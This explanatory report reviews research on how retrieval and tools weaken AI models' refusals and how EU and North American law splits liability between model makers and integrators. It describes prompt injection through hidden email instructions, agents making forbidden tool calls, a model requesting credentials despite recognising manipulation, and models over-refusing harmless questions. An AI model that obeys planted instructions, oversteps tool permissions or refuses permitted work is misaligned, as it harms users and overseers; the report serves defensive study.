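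Companies change these parts often and sometimes urgently. If every new filter rule required a full set of safety tests, a company might hesitate to block an attack that criminals were already using. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring companies to disclose or test again only after a new capability, a measurable shift in behaviour, or the replacement of an important component. A company could then repair a filter at once, publish the new version number, and run further tests only if the repair changed the system's behaviour more widely. It will be difficult to decide how large a shift should count, because answers vary so much between identical runs.

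Both reviews looked only at public information. A company may keep complete records internally and show them to regulators or large customers, so the findings don't mean that companies have lost track of their own systems. One person did the scoring for *Silent Updates*, although a co-author checked the scores against the evidence.

Published labels would also depend on the provider's honesty. An outsider could check a label by repeating the published test on the named version, but only if the company keeps that version available, describes its method in enough detail, and allows such testing in its terms. Six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could discourage independent testers, so Abraham and Bucknall want legal protection for tests done in the public interest.

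## Refusals when the model reads documents or uses tools

Most tests of chat apps and developer interfaces give a model a request and judge its written reply. A model inside an office suite or a phone also sends commands to other programs and summarises documents that software has fetched for it. Since 2024, several studies have found models that refuse a harmful request in conversation but help with it in these settings.

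### Why safety tuning might not carry over

Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests largely by training them on conversations. People or other models rate the replies, and training rewards the model for declining such requests. This learned tendency to refuse may weaken when the input looks unlike the training examples.

An embedded model's work differs from chat in several ways. Harmful content may be scattered through thousands of words of ordinary text. The hidden instructions may tell the model to summarise or search, so a refusal looks like a failure to do the job. The output may be a command, such as a request for a patient's record, with no obvious place for "I can't help with that".

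*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that 15 recent models refused most harmful requests stated openly in long documents, but far fewer when they had to infer the harmful aim. This suggests that document length alone is probably not the main problem.

The other two explanations are closer to conjecture. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* that retrieved text makes a model treat its job as gathering information, or that instructions to retrieve and answer outweigh its safety instructions. Their experiments did not test either idea directly. For commands, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) hypothesize in *Mind the GAP* that a model chooses its words and its tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety tuning mainly affects the words.

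### What retrieval does to refusals

Yu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and four small open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each model responded to harmful requests and to questions designed to reveal stereotypes, first alone and then as an agent that could search Wikipedia or the web. As a control, the team used copies of the four open models that others had altered to refuse less. The table shows how many requests each model refused from one of the two harmful sets. The web results come from one of the team's two web agents.

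| Model | No retrieval | Altered copy, no retrieval | Wikipedia | Web | Web, with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 10% | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 82% | 58% | 65% | 62% | 79% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 88% | 24% | 63% | 61% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 46% | 57% | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | — | 68% | 57% | 73% |

The margins of error are between 4 and 12 percentage points, so chance could explain GPT-4o-mini's small drop with Wikipedia but not the larger drops.

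Answers also became more biased. On a five-point scale where higher scores mean less stereotyping, Gemma's average on one test fell from 4.83 to 2.22 when it could search Wikipedia, well below the 4.39 its altered copy scored without retrieval. Harmfulness changed less than refusal did. GPT-4o-mini's safety score on the requests in the table fell from 4.59 to 4.06 out of 5 with web search, which suggests that many replies that replaced refusals were fairly harmless.

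According to the study's summary, agents with retrieval often behaved less safely than uncensored models without it. This fits the bias results better than the other results, because the uncensored models refused the fewest requests in both harmful sets.

A single retrieved document was enough to cause most of the decline. Neither repeated searches that fetched ten documents each time nor a more accurate search made much further difference. But along with the documents, the agents received search tools and instructions to use them, so the experiment can't show which of these weakened the refusals.

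*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieval and found that a safe model given safe documents could still produce unsafe text. To find out why, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) asked five open models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear on Wikipedia. The researchers chose the documents themselves, giving the models either none, a set that included the answer, pages on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless pages.

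When the documents contained the answer, the models answered between 41% and 91% of the questions correctly, compared with 6% to 26% without documents. The Wikipedia pages used are open to anyone, which makes this increase less alarming, but it would be more concerning with a company's private files. With random pages, the models answered at most about 3% correctly, so long input alone did not make them unsafe. However, random pages are a weak test of whether the models refuse, because many replies said only that the documents did not contain the information. A model that declines for that reason might answer once somebody adds a page that does.

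With pages on the same topic, three models were about as safe as without documents, or safer, a fourth was slightly less safe, and Qwen2.5-7B gave clearly more harmful answers. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B answered from its own training after noting that the documents lacked the answer, although it had refused the same question without documents.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found a similar effect even with pages that warned against the harmful act. They rated replies from eight open models from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full help). The average was 1.80 without retrieval, 2.25 when the model retrieved a page of warnings or counterarguments, and 2.66 across pages of every kind. With off-topic pages, it was 1.72. The researchers think that a relevant page leads the model to recall related knowledge, and harmful details in the replies were often absent from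 the page.

The effect of the warning pages depended heavily on the model. Scores rose by an average of 0.70 for the four Qwen models and 0.20 for the other four. This largely reconciles the result with that of Indira Saravanan and Fraser, whose one clear exception was also a Qwen model.

### Retrieved text that makes a model refuse too much

Retrieval can also cause false refusals. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces RAGREFUSE, a set of tests that pairs harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven retrieved passages, some of which contain harmful instructions. For example, a harmless question about evaluating chest pain might come with two sensible passages and one about a fake medical certificate.

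Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama rarely refused when all the passages were harmless, but it refused more often as the number of harmful passages increased. Its refusals were most common in chemistry. The study tested only two small models, so it can show that the problem exists and that models differ greatly, but not how common the problem is.

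Retrieval made models refuse too little in one study and too much in the other, but the results are compatible because the studies used different requests and documents. Yu and colleagues mostly counted refusals of requests that models should refuse, and their agents fetched whatever a normal search returned. Maskey and colleagues counted refusals of harmless questions and deliberately added harmful text.

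A tendency to react to the overall appearance of the input, instead of working out what the user wants, could explain both results, though neither study tested this. A harmful request surrounded by encyclopedia pages would look like research, and a harmless question surrounded by dangerous instructions would look like a dangerous request. If so, making the model more cautious in general would lead it to answer fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones, and developers using Apple's framework have already run into many false refusals.

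### When the output is a command

Early evidence on tools came from BrowserART, a 2024 test of AI agents that operate a web browser. Cartagena and Teixeira cite the finding that an agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model, attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks that the model refused in chat. People had rewritten the requests to make them more persuasive.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request appeared as ordinary chat, as chat with tools, and as chat with tools plus pressure or jailbreak-style wording. Half the requests were harmful. A tool call counted as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by asking for protected health data or leaving out a required approval. Ordinary software checked the calls, so their scores did not depend on an AI judge's opinion.

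| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Of those, unsafe call with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

The highest figure, 66%, applies to one model under pressure. Pressure made little or no difference to the other four models, so most of the gap appeared with ordinary requests.

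An example with invented numbers shows why the chat score is misleading. A tester sends a model 100 harmful requests in chat. The model refuses 90, so the tester reports a failure rate of 10%. When the model has tools, 30 of the 90 requests it refused in chat lead to unsafe calls. The other ten may also lead to unsafe calls, so the failure rate with tools is between 30% and 40%, at least three times the rate in chat.

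The chat score can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model refuses only 70 of the 100 requests in chat, but only 7 of those 70 lead to an unsafe call. If half of the requests that each model did not refuse also lead to unsafe calls, the first model makes 35 unsafe calls (30 from requests it refused in chat and 5 from the rest) and the second makes 22 (7 and 15). The second model is therefore safer to connect to tools, despite its worse chat score.

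Refusals in chat still help predict whether a model will make an unsafe call with tools. The published rates imply that Llama made an unsafe call for about 23% of the requests it had refused in chat, compared with 48% of those it had not. For Qwen the figures are about 52% and 62%, so its refusals in chat are a weak predictor of what it will do with tools.

Command R's low rate is partly due to how rarely it uses tools. It called one for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. A company might reject it as unhelpful before considering its safety.

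Gupta and colleagues changed the wording along with the setting, because the versions with tools included requests for particular tools by name. Some of the gap may come from that wording. This matters less for a product than for a theory of how models work, since hidden instructions and user requests often name tools.

A refusal in the same reply as a tool call doesn't guarantee safety either. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages. When a model called the tool for a harmful request, it also refused in words 33.6% of the time. Counting tool calls alone would also be misleading, because Mistral-7B fetched a page for only 7.8% of harmful requests but gave a harmful answer to 67.2% of them, mostly from information learned in training.

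### How hidden instructions change tool use

In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models from leading companies on tasks in six regulated fields. Their GAP benchmark produced 17,420 usable results. The tools were simulated and returned invented data. A run counted as safe if the model attempted no forbidden tool call. The hidden instructions came in three versions: a neutral one, one that told the model to check whether an action was authorised, and one that told it to use tools readily. The table shows the share of safe runs for harmful requests.

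| Model | Neutral | Safety wording | Wording that encourages tools | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 points |

Because integrators usually write their own hidden instructions, two companies could build on GPT-5.2 and get very different results. A developer might add the wording that encourages tool use just to make an assistant more helpful. With that wording, GPT-5.2 refused in its final text in 266 runs, and in 211 of them (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. Some of these refusals may have been genuine, because a model might fetch private data, recognise the problem and decline to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira still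 count the call as a violation, which is fair where looking at the data is itself forbidden.

DeepSeek appears safer when the instructions encourage tool use, mainly because it used tools less. The share of its runs without any tool call rose from 7% to 35%, and its average number of calls per run fell from 3.4 to 1.8. Cartagena and Teixeira similarly attribute Claude's lead to low tool use. With neutral instructions, Claude made no call in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time.

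That comparison is a little unfair to Claude because it leaves out runs in which the model made no tool call, and making no call is often the right response to a harmful request. It would be better to check whether the model still uses tools for legitimate requests, as Gupta and colleagues did with Command R.

Claude's failures followed a different pattern. In one run, it recognised an attempt to manipulate it and decided not to bypass any security, but then requested four sets of login credentials because it assumed access controls would stop anyone who lacked permission. A rule outside the model blocked the request. That assumption would be risky in a real product, since the attacks on Copilot passed its permission checks.

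### Recognising danger and acting on it

In both of these tests, the user asked for something harmful, but no user does in *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It contains 300 pairs of situations that differ in only one fact, which makes an action safe or unsafe. In one pair, an agent is about to upload a file, and the policy either permits or forbids the transfer.

The researchers gave six models the same facts in different formats. In one, the model had to say whether to allow or block a proposed action. In another, it continued the task and could take the proposed action, choose an alternative or stop. The researchers measured how much the decisive fact changed the response. For example, a model that blocked 10% of the safe actions and 70% of the unsafe ones scored 60 points.

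All six models scored lower when they chose the next action than when they judged a proposed one. Qwen3.8-27B fell from 73.2 points to 42.0, and GLM-4.7-Flash from 58.8 to 1.7. When asked to judge the actions, GLM blocked 59% of the unsafe ones and almost none of the safe ones. When it continued the task, it took the proposed action in every safe case and 98% of the unsafe ones.

GLM could often use the fact to judge an action, but the fact hardly affected what it did, so its problem was not simply a lack of knowledge. The test covers only one step, with an action already proposed, so it doesn't show whether a model would correct itself later. Two people checked 120 of the pairs, and both approved 87.5% of them on every criterion. A few flawed pairs could not explain a drop as large as GLM's.

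### The refusal signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked inside their five models. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The team averaged these numbers over harmful chat requests and over harmless ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They measured a new request's refusal signal by how far it moves the model's numbers in that direction.

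When tools were available, the signal was weaker in every model except Llama. In all five models, unsafe calls were more common when the signal was weaker. Given one harmful request that led to an unsafe call and one that didn't, comparing their signal strengths would identify the one that did between 76% and 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

If the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, restoring the signal to the strength it has in chat should prevent them. When the researchers tried this, it reversed 24% of Qwen's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's, 34% of Command R's, 13% of Llama's and 90% of Gemma's. Most of the reversals happened because the model no longer called any tool. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

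The success may have been limited because the signal seems to influence whether a model acts more than which action it chooses, so strengthening it does not turn a bad tool call into a good one. Refusal may also depend on other directions or parts of the model that the researchers did not change. In Llama, tools had barely weakened the signal, so there was little to restore.

The measurement may also be part of the problem. A good refusal signal should affect refusals without disturbing the model's ordinary output, and only Command R's passed the researchers' check for this. Even Gemma's 90% is less impressive than it looks, because the model had made unsafe calls on only 13% of prompts, and in nearly all the reversals it made no call.

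These results only partly support the idea that words and tool calls come from separate processes. In Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, the directions measured in chat and with tools were similar, so tools seem to weaken a signal shared by both settings. In Llama and Command R, the directions were quite different. The GAP results also suggest that words and tool calls are connected, because safety wording improved the tool calls of all six models.

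### Remedies

Better hidden instructions are the easiest remedy, and they helped in most of the tests. Gupta and colleagues measured how often requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Adding safety wording cut that rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. In Yu and colleagues' tests, reminders restored much of the refusal that Llama and Gemma had lost with web search. For Mistral, they made no real difference in one of the two web agents but raised refusals from 47% to 67% in the other. An integrator can add such wording in minutes but has to test it with the particular model and agent software.

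Further safety training has less predictable effects. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal and colleagues trained seven models on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, none of which included tool calls. In three models, tool calls for harmful requests fell by 20 to 62 percentage points, and the models still used the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests. This is good evidence that chat training can carry over to tool use. The other four models used tools less for harmless requests or produced broken output. The team trained each model only once, so another run might give different results. Nobody has yet compared this method with training directly on tool calls.

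Adjusting a model's internal signals has worked poorly as a general remedy. Strengthening the refusal signal enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed most useful ones or made the output unreadable. Maskey and colleagues used a related method to cut Llama's false refusal rate from 53.4% to 4.3%. However, they reported results only for harmless questions, so it is unclear whether the adjusted model still refused harmful ones.

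Safety improves a little when the model fetches a page in response to a neutral request and receives the harmful request only afterwards. In Nawal and colleagues' retrieval study, this order lowered the average score from 2.66 to 2.44. An approval step looks more promising. In SameFact, presenting the decision as a checkpoint made all six models respond more strongly to the decisive fact, by 8 to 29 points. A product could add such a checkpoint before each risky action, though this would cause some delay.

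Whether a filter stops a harmful page can depend on the user's request. Nawal and colleagues gave one filter both the request and the retrieved page, and it stopped 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of the 488 harmless ones. When they replaced the harmful request with a neutral request to summarise, the filter stopped only 35.0% of the same pages. Summarising is one of the most common uses of an embedded model, so a filter that performs well in chat may miss much of the harmful content in an email or document feature.

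Fixed rules in the software around the model do not depend on the model's judgement. In the GAP tests with neutral instructions, rules that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed private data reduced leaks by 6 to 31 percentage points. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, though the study could have missed a change smaller than about ten points. An integrator can accept this because a blocked call does no harm. But the rules check each call separately, so they can miss a series of permitted calls that together do something forbidden.

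### Do the results apply to newer models?

None of these studies tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer. Most used open models, because researchers can retrain them and examine their internal signals. GAP comes closest to current products, but the models it tested date from early 2026 or before.

Making a model larger does not by itself remove the problem. Yu and colleagues compared Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were generally safer but that all of them became less safe with retrieval. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did worse than two much smaller models.

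Better safety tuning may help more. Nawal and colleagues repeated their test of warning pages on six closed or larger models. All six models' scores rose, but the increase was less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, compared with 0.45 for the open models. Scores for the two Gemini models rose by 0.39 and 0.61. Retrieval may therefore be a minor problem for some well-defended models and a serious one for others.

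The evidence on tools is less reassuring, because GAP showed that even GPT-5.2, a leading model at the time, behaved in ways that depended heavily on a few sentences of hidden instructions. Newer models may have improved, especially if their makers now train them on tool calls as well as text, but a good score on chat tests wouldn't show that.

Results for small models are also still relevant to embedded AI. Apple's standard on-device model is about the same size as the two smallest models in Yu and colleagues' study, so a writing tool or email summarizer may behave more like those models than like the same company's best chatbot.

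## How the law divides responsibility between model makers and product makers

A model maker can change a model's behaviour with an update, and an integrator can change it with a few sentences of hidden instructions. When the product harms someone, courts and regulators have to decide which company is responsible. In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for companies to meet before any harm occurs. The new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation afterwards, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both sets duties and allows compensation claims where personal data is involved. The United States and Canada have no national equivalent of the AI Act, so courts there have relied on older rules about products and careless statements.

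### Roles in the EU AI Act

A company's duties under the Act depend on its role.

| Role | Who holds it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name | Google, for Gemini |
| Provider of an AI system | Whoever puts a finished system on the market under its own name | The maker of a recruitment tool |
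| Downstream provider | The provider of a system that contains a model, whether its own or another company's | The developer of a travel app built on Gemini |
| Deployer | An organisation or person that uses a system for work | A travel agency whose staff use the app |

Every downstream provider is also the provider of an AI system. People who use an assistant privately have no duties under the Act.

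A model provider must give downstream providers enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties, although it may protect trade secrets. It must also keep technical records for regulators, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classifies as carrying "systemic risk", must also test them with simulated attacks, secure them and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

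The integrator has to give its customers much less information, unless the system is high-risk. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so its provider must tell employers how accurate it is, what its known risks are and how to supervise it. The provider of an ordinary email assistant, which isn't high-risk, mainly has to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, so a business that buys the assistant has no right under the Act to learn how well it resists planted instructions. An employer that started using the assistant to rank job applicants could turn it into a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties itself.

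### When an integrator becomes a model provider

Many integrators train a model further on their own material. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when this makes them providers of a new model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the guidelines are not binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

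The test is whether the integrator has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. The Commission's indicative threshold is extra training that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that this threshold applies only to other companies, because changes by the original developer count as part of the same model's lifecycle.

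An invented example shows how high the threshold is. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, which puts the threshold, a third of that, at 10²⁵. An integrator that trains the model further on 100 million tokens, roughly a thousand long books, would use 6 × 10¹⁹ calculations. It could use 160,000 times as many and still be below the threshold.

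According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, an integrator above the threshold has to document only its own changes. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the integrator must meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission.

The computing power used to change a model is a poor guide to how much the change affects safety. The altered models that Yu and colleagues used as controls refused far fewer harmful requests than the originals, and such alterations usually take very little training. Hidden instructions require no training, but they greatly changed how safely models used tools in the GAP tests. Because the computing threshold is only an indication, the Commission could still decide that someone who removed a model's refusals had significantly changed its systemic risk. An integrator that writes bad instructions remains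 a system provider and has few duties if the system is not high-risk.

### Companies with several roles, and the dates that apply

A company that builds its own model into its own product has the duties of both a model maker and a product maker. Google is the provider of both Gemini and the assistant in Gmail, and it would still have the duties for models if it never sold Gemini separately. The Commission's AI Office can supervise the model and the product together when one company developed both. This is simpler for regulators than supervising a chain of companies, but nobody outside the company receives the documentation that an independent integrator would get.

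It is harder to identify a model's provider when more than one company helped make it. Reports about a licensed version of Gemini might suggest that Google built Apple's largest model to order. If so, Apple would probably still be the model's provider in the EU, because the definition of a provider covers a company that has another company develop a model and markets it under its own name.

The Act's duties begin at different times. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed the timetable. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

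| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; duties to tell people about AI |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit (postponed from August 2026) |
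| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (postponed from August 2027) |

The Commission can currently fine a model maker, but an employer that uses the model to rank applicants does not yet have to meet the high-risk rules.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Product liability law, not the AI Act, gives injured people a right to compensation. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were careful. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and settles an old dispute over whether software is a product. It is, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Free, open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial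 product is responsible for its defects.

Information still does not count as a product under the new directive. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not liable as a manufacturer for a column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt, but only the advice was faulty. If an AI Overview gave the same advice, Google could argue that its answer was also just information. The injured person could reply that software which produces such an answer is defective. Courts have yet to decide who is right.

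#### Defects and components

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Courts also consider the possible effects of other products that people can be expected to connect to it. It is unclear how this test applies to planted instructions. No model resists all of them, so a manufacturer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect resistance. A claimant could answer that an assistant that cannot reliably ignore instructions in a stranger's email should not be able to act on them.

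The maker of a defective component is liable too, and a model inside an email assistant is probably a component. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* explains that several companies can be jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can try to recover a share from the others. A component maker can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the design of the finished product, so a model maker would blame the tools and data the integrator had connected.

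A manufacturer remains responsible while it can still supply updates, as most makers of models and assistants can. Failure to provide security updates is one of the grounds for liability (Covington, 2025). Companies can share the cost among themselves by contract, but they cannot exclude or limit their liability to an injured person that way (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Apple's terms for app developers could therefore affect who finally pays, but not whether an injured user can claim.

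The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim did not use for work. It also drops the €500 of property damage that victims previously had to bear themselves (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not change JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026).

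#### Evidence

A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. This is hard when the hidden instructions, the logs and the model all belong to the defendant. The directive therefore lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), courts can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

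Courts can also presume part of the claimant's case, leaving the defendant to disprove it. They may presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use or if the defendant failed to disclose evidence. If the claimant has proved a defect and the damage is typical of it, courts may presume that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

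These rules would help most if the company had kept good records. The review of 13 providers found that outsiders could not connect published safety tests to the systems answering users. A court order might reveal that connection, but only if the defendant has evidence of it. If a company never recorded which model version and filters handled a request, the claimant would have to rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases.

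Defendants also have a defence for "development risks", meaning defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. It would probably not help much in cases involving planted instructions, because researchers have described that weakness publicly since at least 2023. The defence does not cover a discoverable defect, even if nobody could repair it.

#### Which products and countries are ready

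The directive's original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but Reed Smith reports that a correction changed this to after 8 December, which includes products released on the 9th. The cutoff date is hard to apply to an assistant that customers have used for years and that changes every month. A substantial modification can count as a new release, but courts will have to decide whether replacing the model without changing the interface is substantial enough.

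Each country also has to turn the directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. The table combines Reed Smith's survey from about August 2026 with later news from Januschewsky and Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

| Stage in August 2026 | Countries | Known changes by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania | — |
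| Draft law | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden | Germany published its final law on 27 October; Sweden's proposed law would start on 1 January 2027 |
| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania | Austria's draft reached parliament on 23 October, but the government had not introduced a bill by 4 December |
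| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain | — |

If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and the person may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

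National versions of the directive also differ. Finland offers no development-risk defence, while Germany and several other countries keep it. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold for the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult, which Reed Smith doubts the directive allows. Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's covers only existing evidence. The same leak of a model's logs could therefore be easier to investigate in Denmark than in Finland. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the practical effect of the German rules to become clear only with the first court decisions.

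### Garcia and Moffatt

A court in Florida came close to deciding whether an AI company is liable for a model in someone else's product. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, as well as its founders and Google. The founders had developed language models at Google before starting the company, and Google rehired them in 2024 in a deal that also gave it a licence to the company's technology.

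In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025 to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The EU draws a similar distinction between software and information.

Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. Under American law, a component supplier is usually liable only if the part was defective or the supplier played a substantial role in building it into the finished product. Garcia alleged that Google had helped integrate its models into the app, which was enough for the claim to continue. Google denied that it had created, designed or managed the app or any part of it. A company that only sells access to a model through a developer interface would have a stronger defence than Google, because it takes little part in designing its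 customers' products.

In its ruling, the court assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, and they were never tested at trial. In January 2026, Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, as did several other families with similar cases. The ruling shows that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but not that Google was liable.

In Canada, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned the company that used a chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website said customers could not claim the discount after travelling. When Moffatt asked for the money, Air Canada refused.

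British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that Air Canada had carelessly misled Moffatt. It understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

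The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot gave its answer in November 2022, so it may not have used a large language model. But the reasoning does not depend on the technology or on who supplied it. Moffatt could claim from Air Canada, the company he had dealt with, without getting involved in any dispute between it and a supplier. The EU's new directive would not have helped him because his loss was purely financial, although European contract and consumer law might have.

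### A planted email and three companies

Suppose company A offers a model through its developer interface. Company B uses the model in an email assistant, and C, a travel agency, buys the assistant for its staff. A stranger sends C an email containing hidden instructions. When an employee asks the assistant to summarize the day's messages, it sends a customer's name, address and travel dates to the stranger. All three companies and the customer are in the EU, where the directive is in force.

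| EU law | Company A (model) | Company B (assistant) | Employer C (user) | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Had to give B documentation; if the model carries systemic risk, also had to test and secure it | Had to make clear that people were dealing with AI | Few duties, because the assistant is not high-risk | Whether A must tell B how often planted instructions succeed, and whether one leak is a serious incident |
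| Product Liability Directive | Owes nothing for the leak alone | Owes nothing for the leak alone | Not a manufacturer | Whether the model was defective, if the customer also suffers a medically recognised injury |
| GDPR | Probably has to handle the data securely on B's behalf | Must protect the data and tell C about the leak | Must protect the data, may have to report the leak, and may owe compensation | What security is adequate when no defence is reliable |
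| Cyber Resilience Act | Depends on how it supplies the model | May have to report the attack to the authorities | Not a manufacturer | Whether a cloud assistant is covered, and whether obeying planted text is a "vulnerability" |

The directive does little to help the customer here. It distinguishes leaking data from destroying or corrupting it, and an invasion of privacy does not by itself lead to compensation. If the stranger uses the travel dates to defraud the customer, the loss is purely financial, which the directive does not cover either. Data theft, the main harm in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, therefore falls mostly outside the law that Europe updated for software.

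The result would be different if B sold a home assistant and the planted email made it open a window, as Nassi and colleagues made Gemini do. If rain then ruined €6,000 of furniture, the owner could claim the full sum from B or, if the model was defective, from A. Neither company could reduce the payment by blaming the stranger who planted the email. If B paid and a court put A's share at 40%, B could recover €2,400 from A. If A had gone bankrupt, B would bear the whole loss and the owner would still receive the full €6,000.

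#### What data protection law adds

The customer would rely on the GDPR for the leaked travel details. C is the controller, because it decides why and how to use the customer's data. B is a processor, which handles the data on C's behalf, and A is probably another processor working for B. C must report the leak to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. B must tell C without undue delay. But an attack like EchoLeak leaves no visible sign, so C might never learn of the leak and the 72 hours might never begin.

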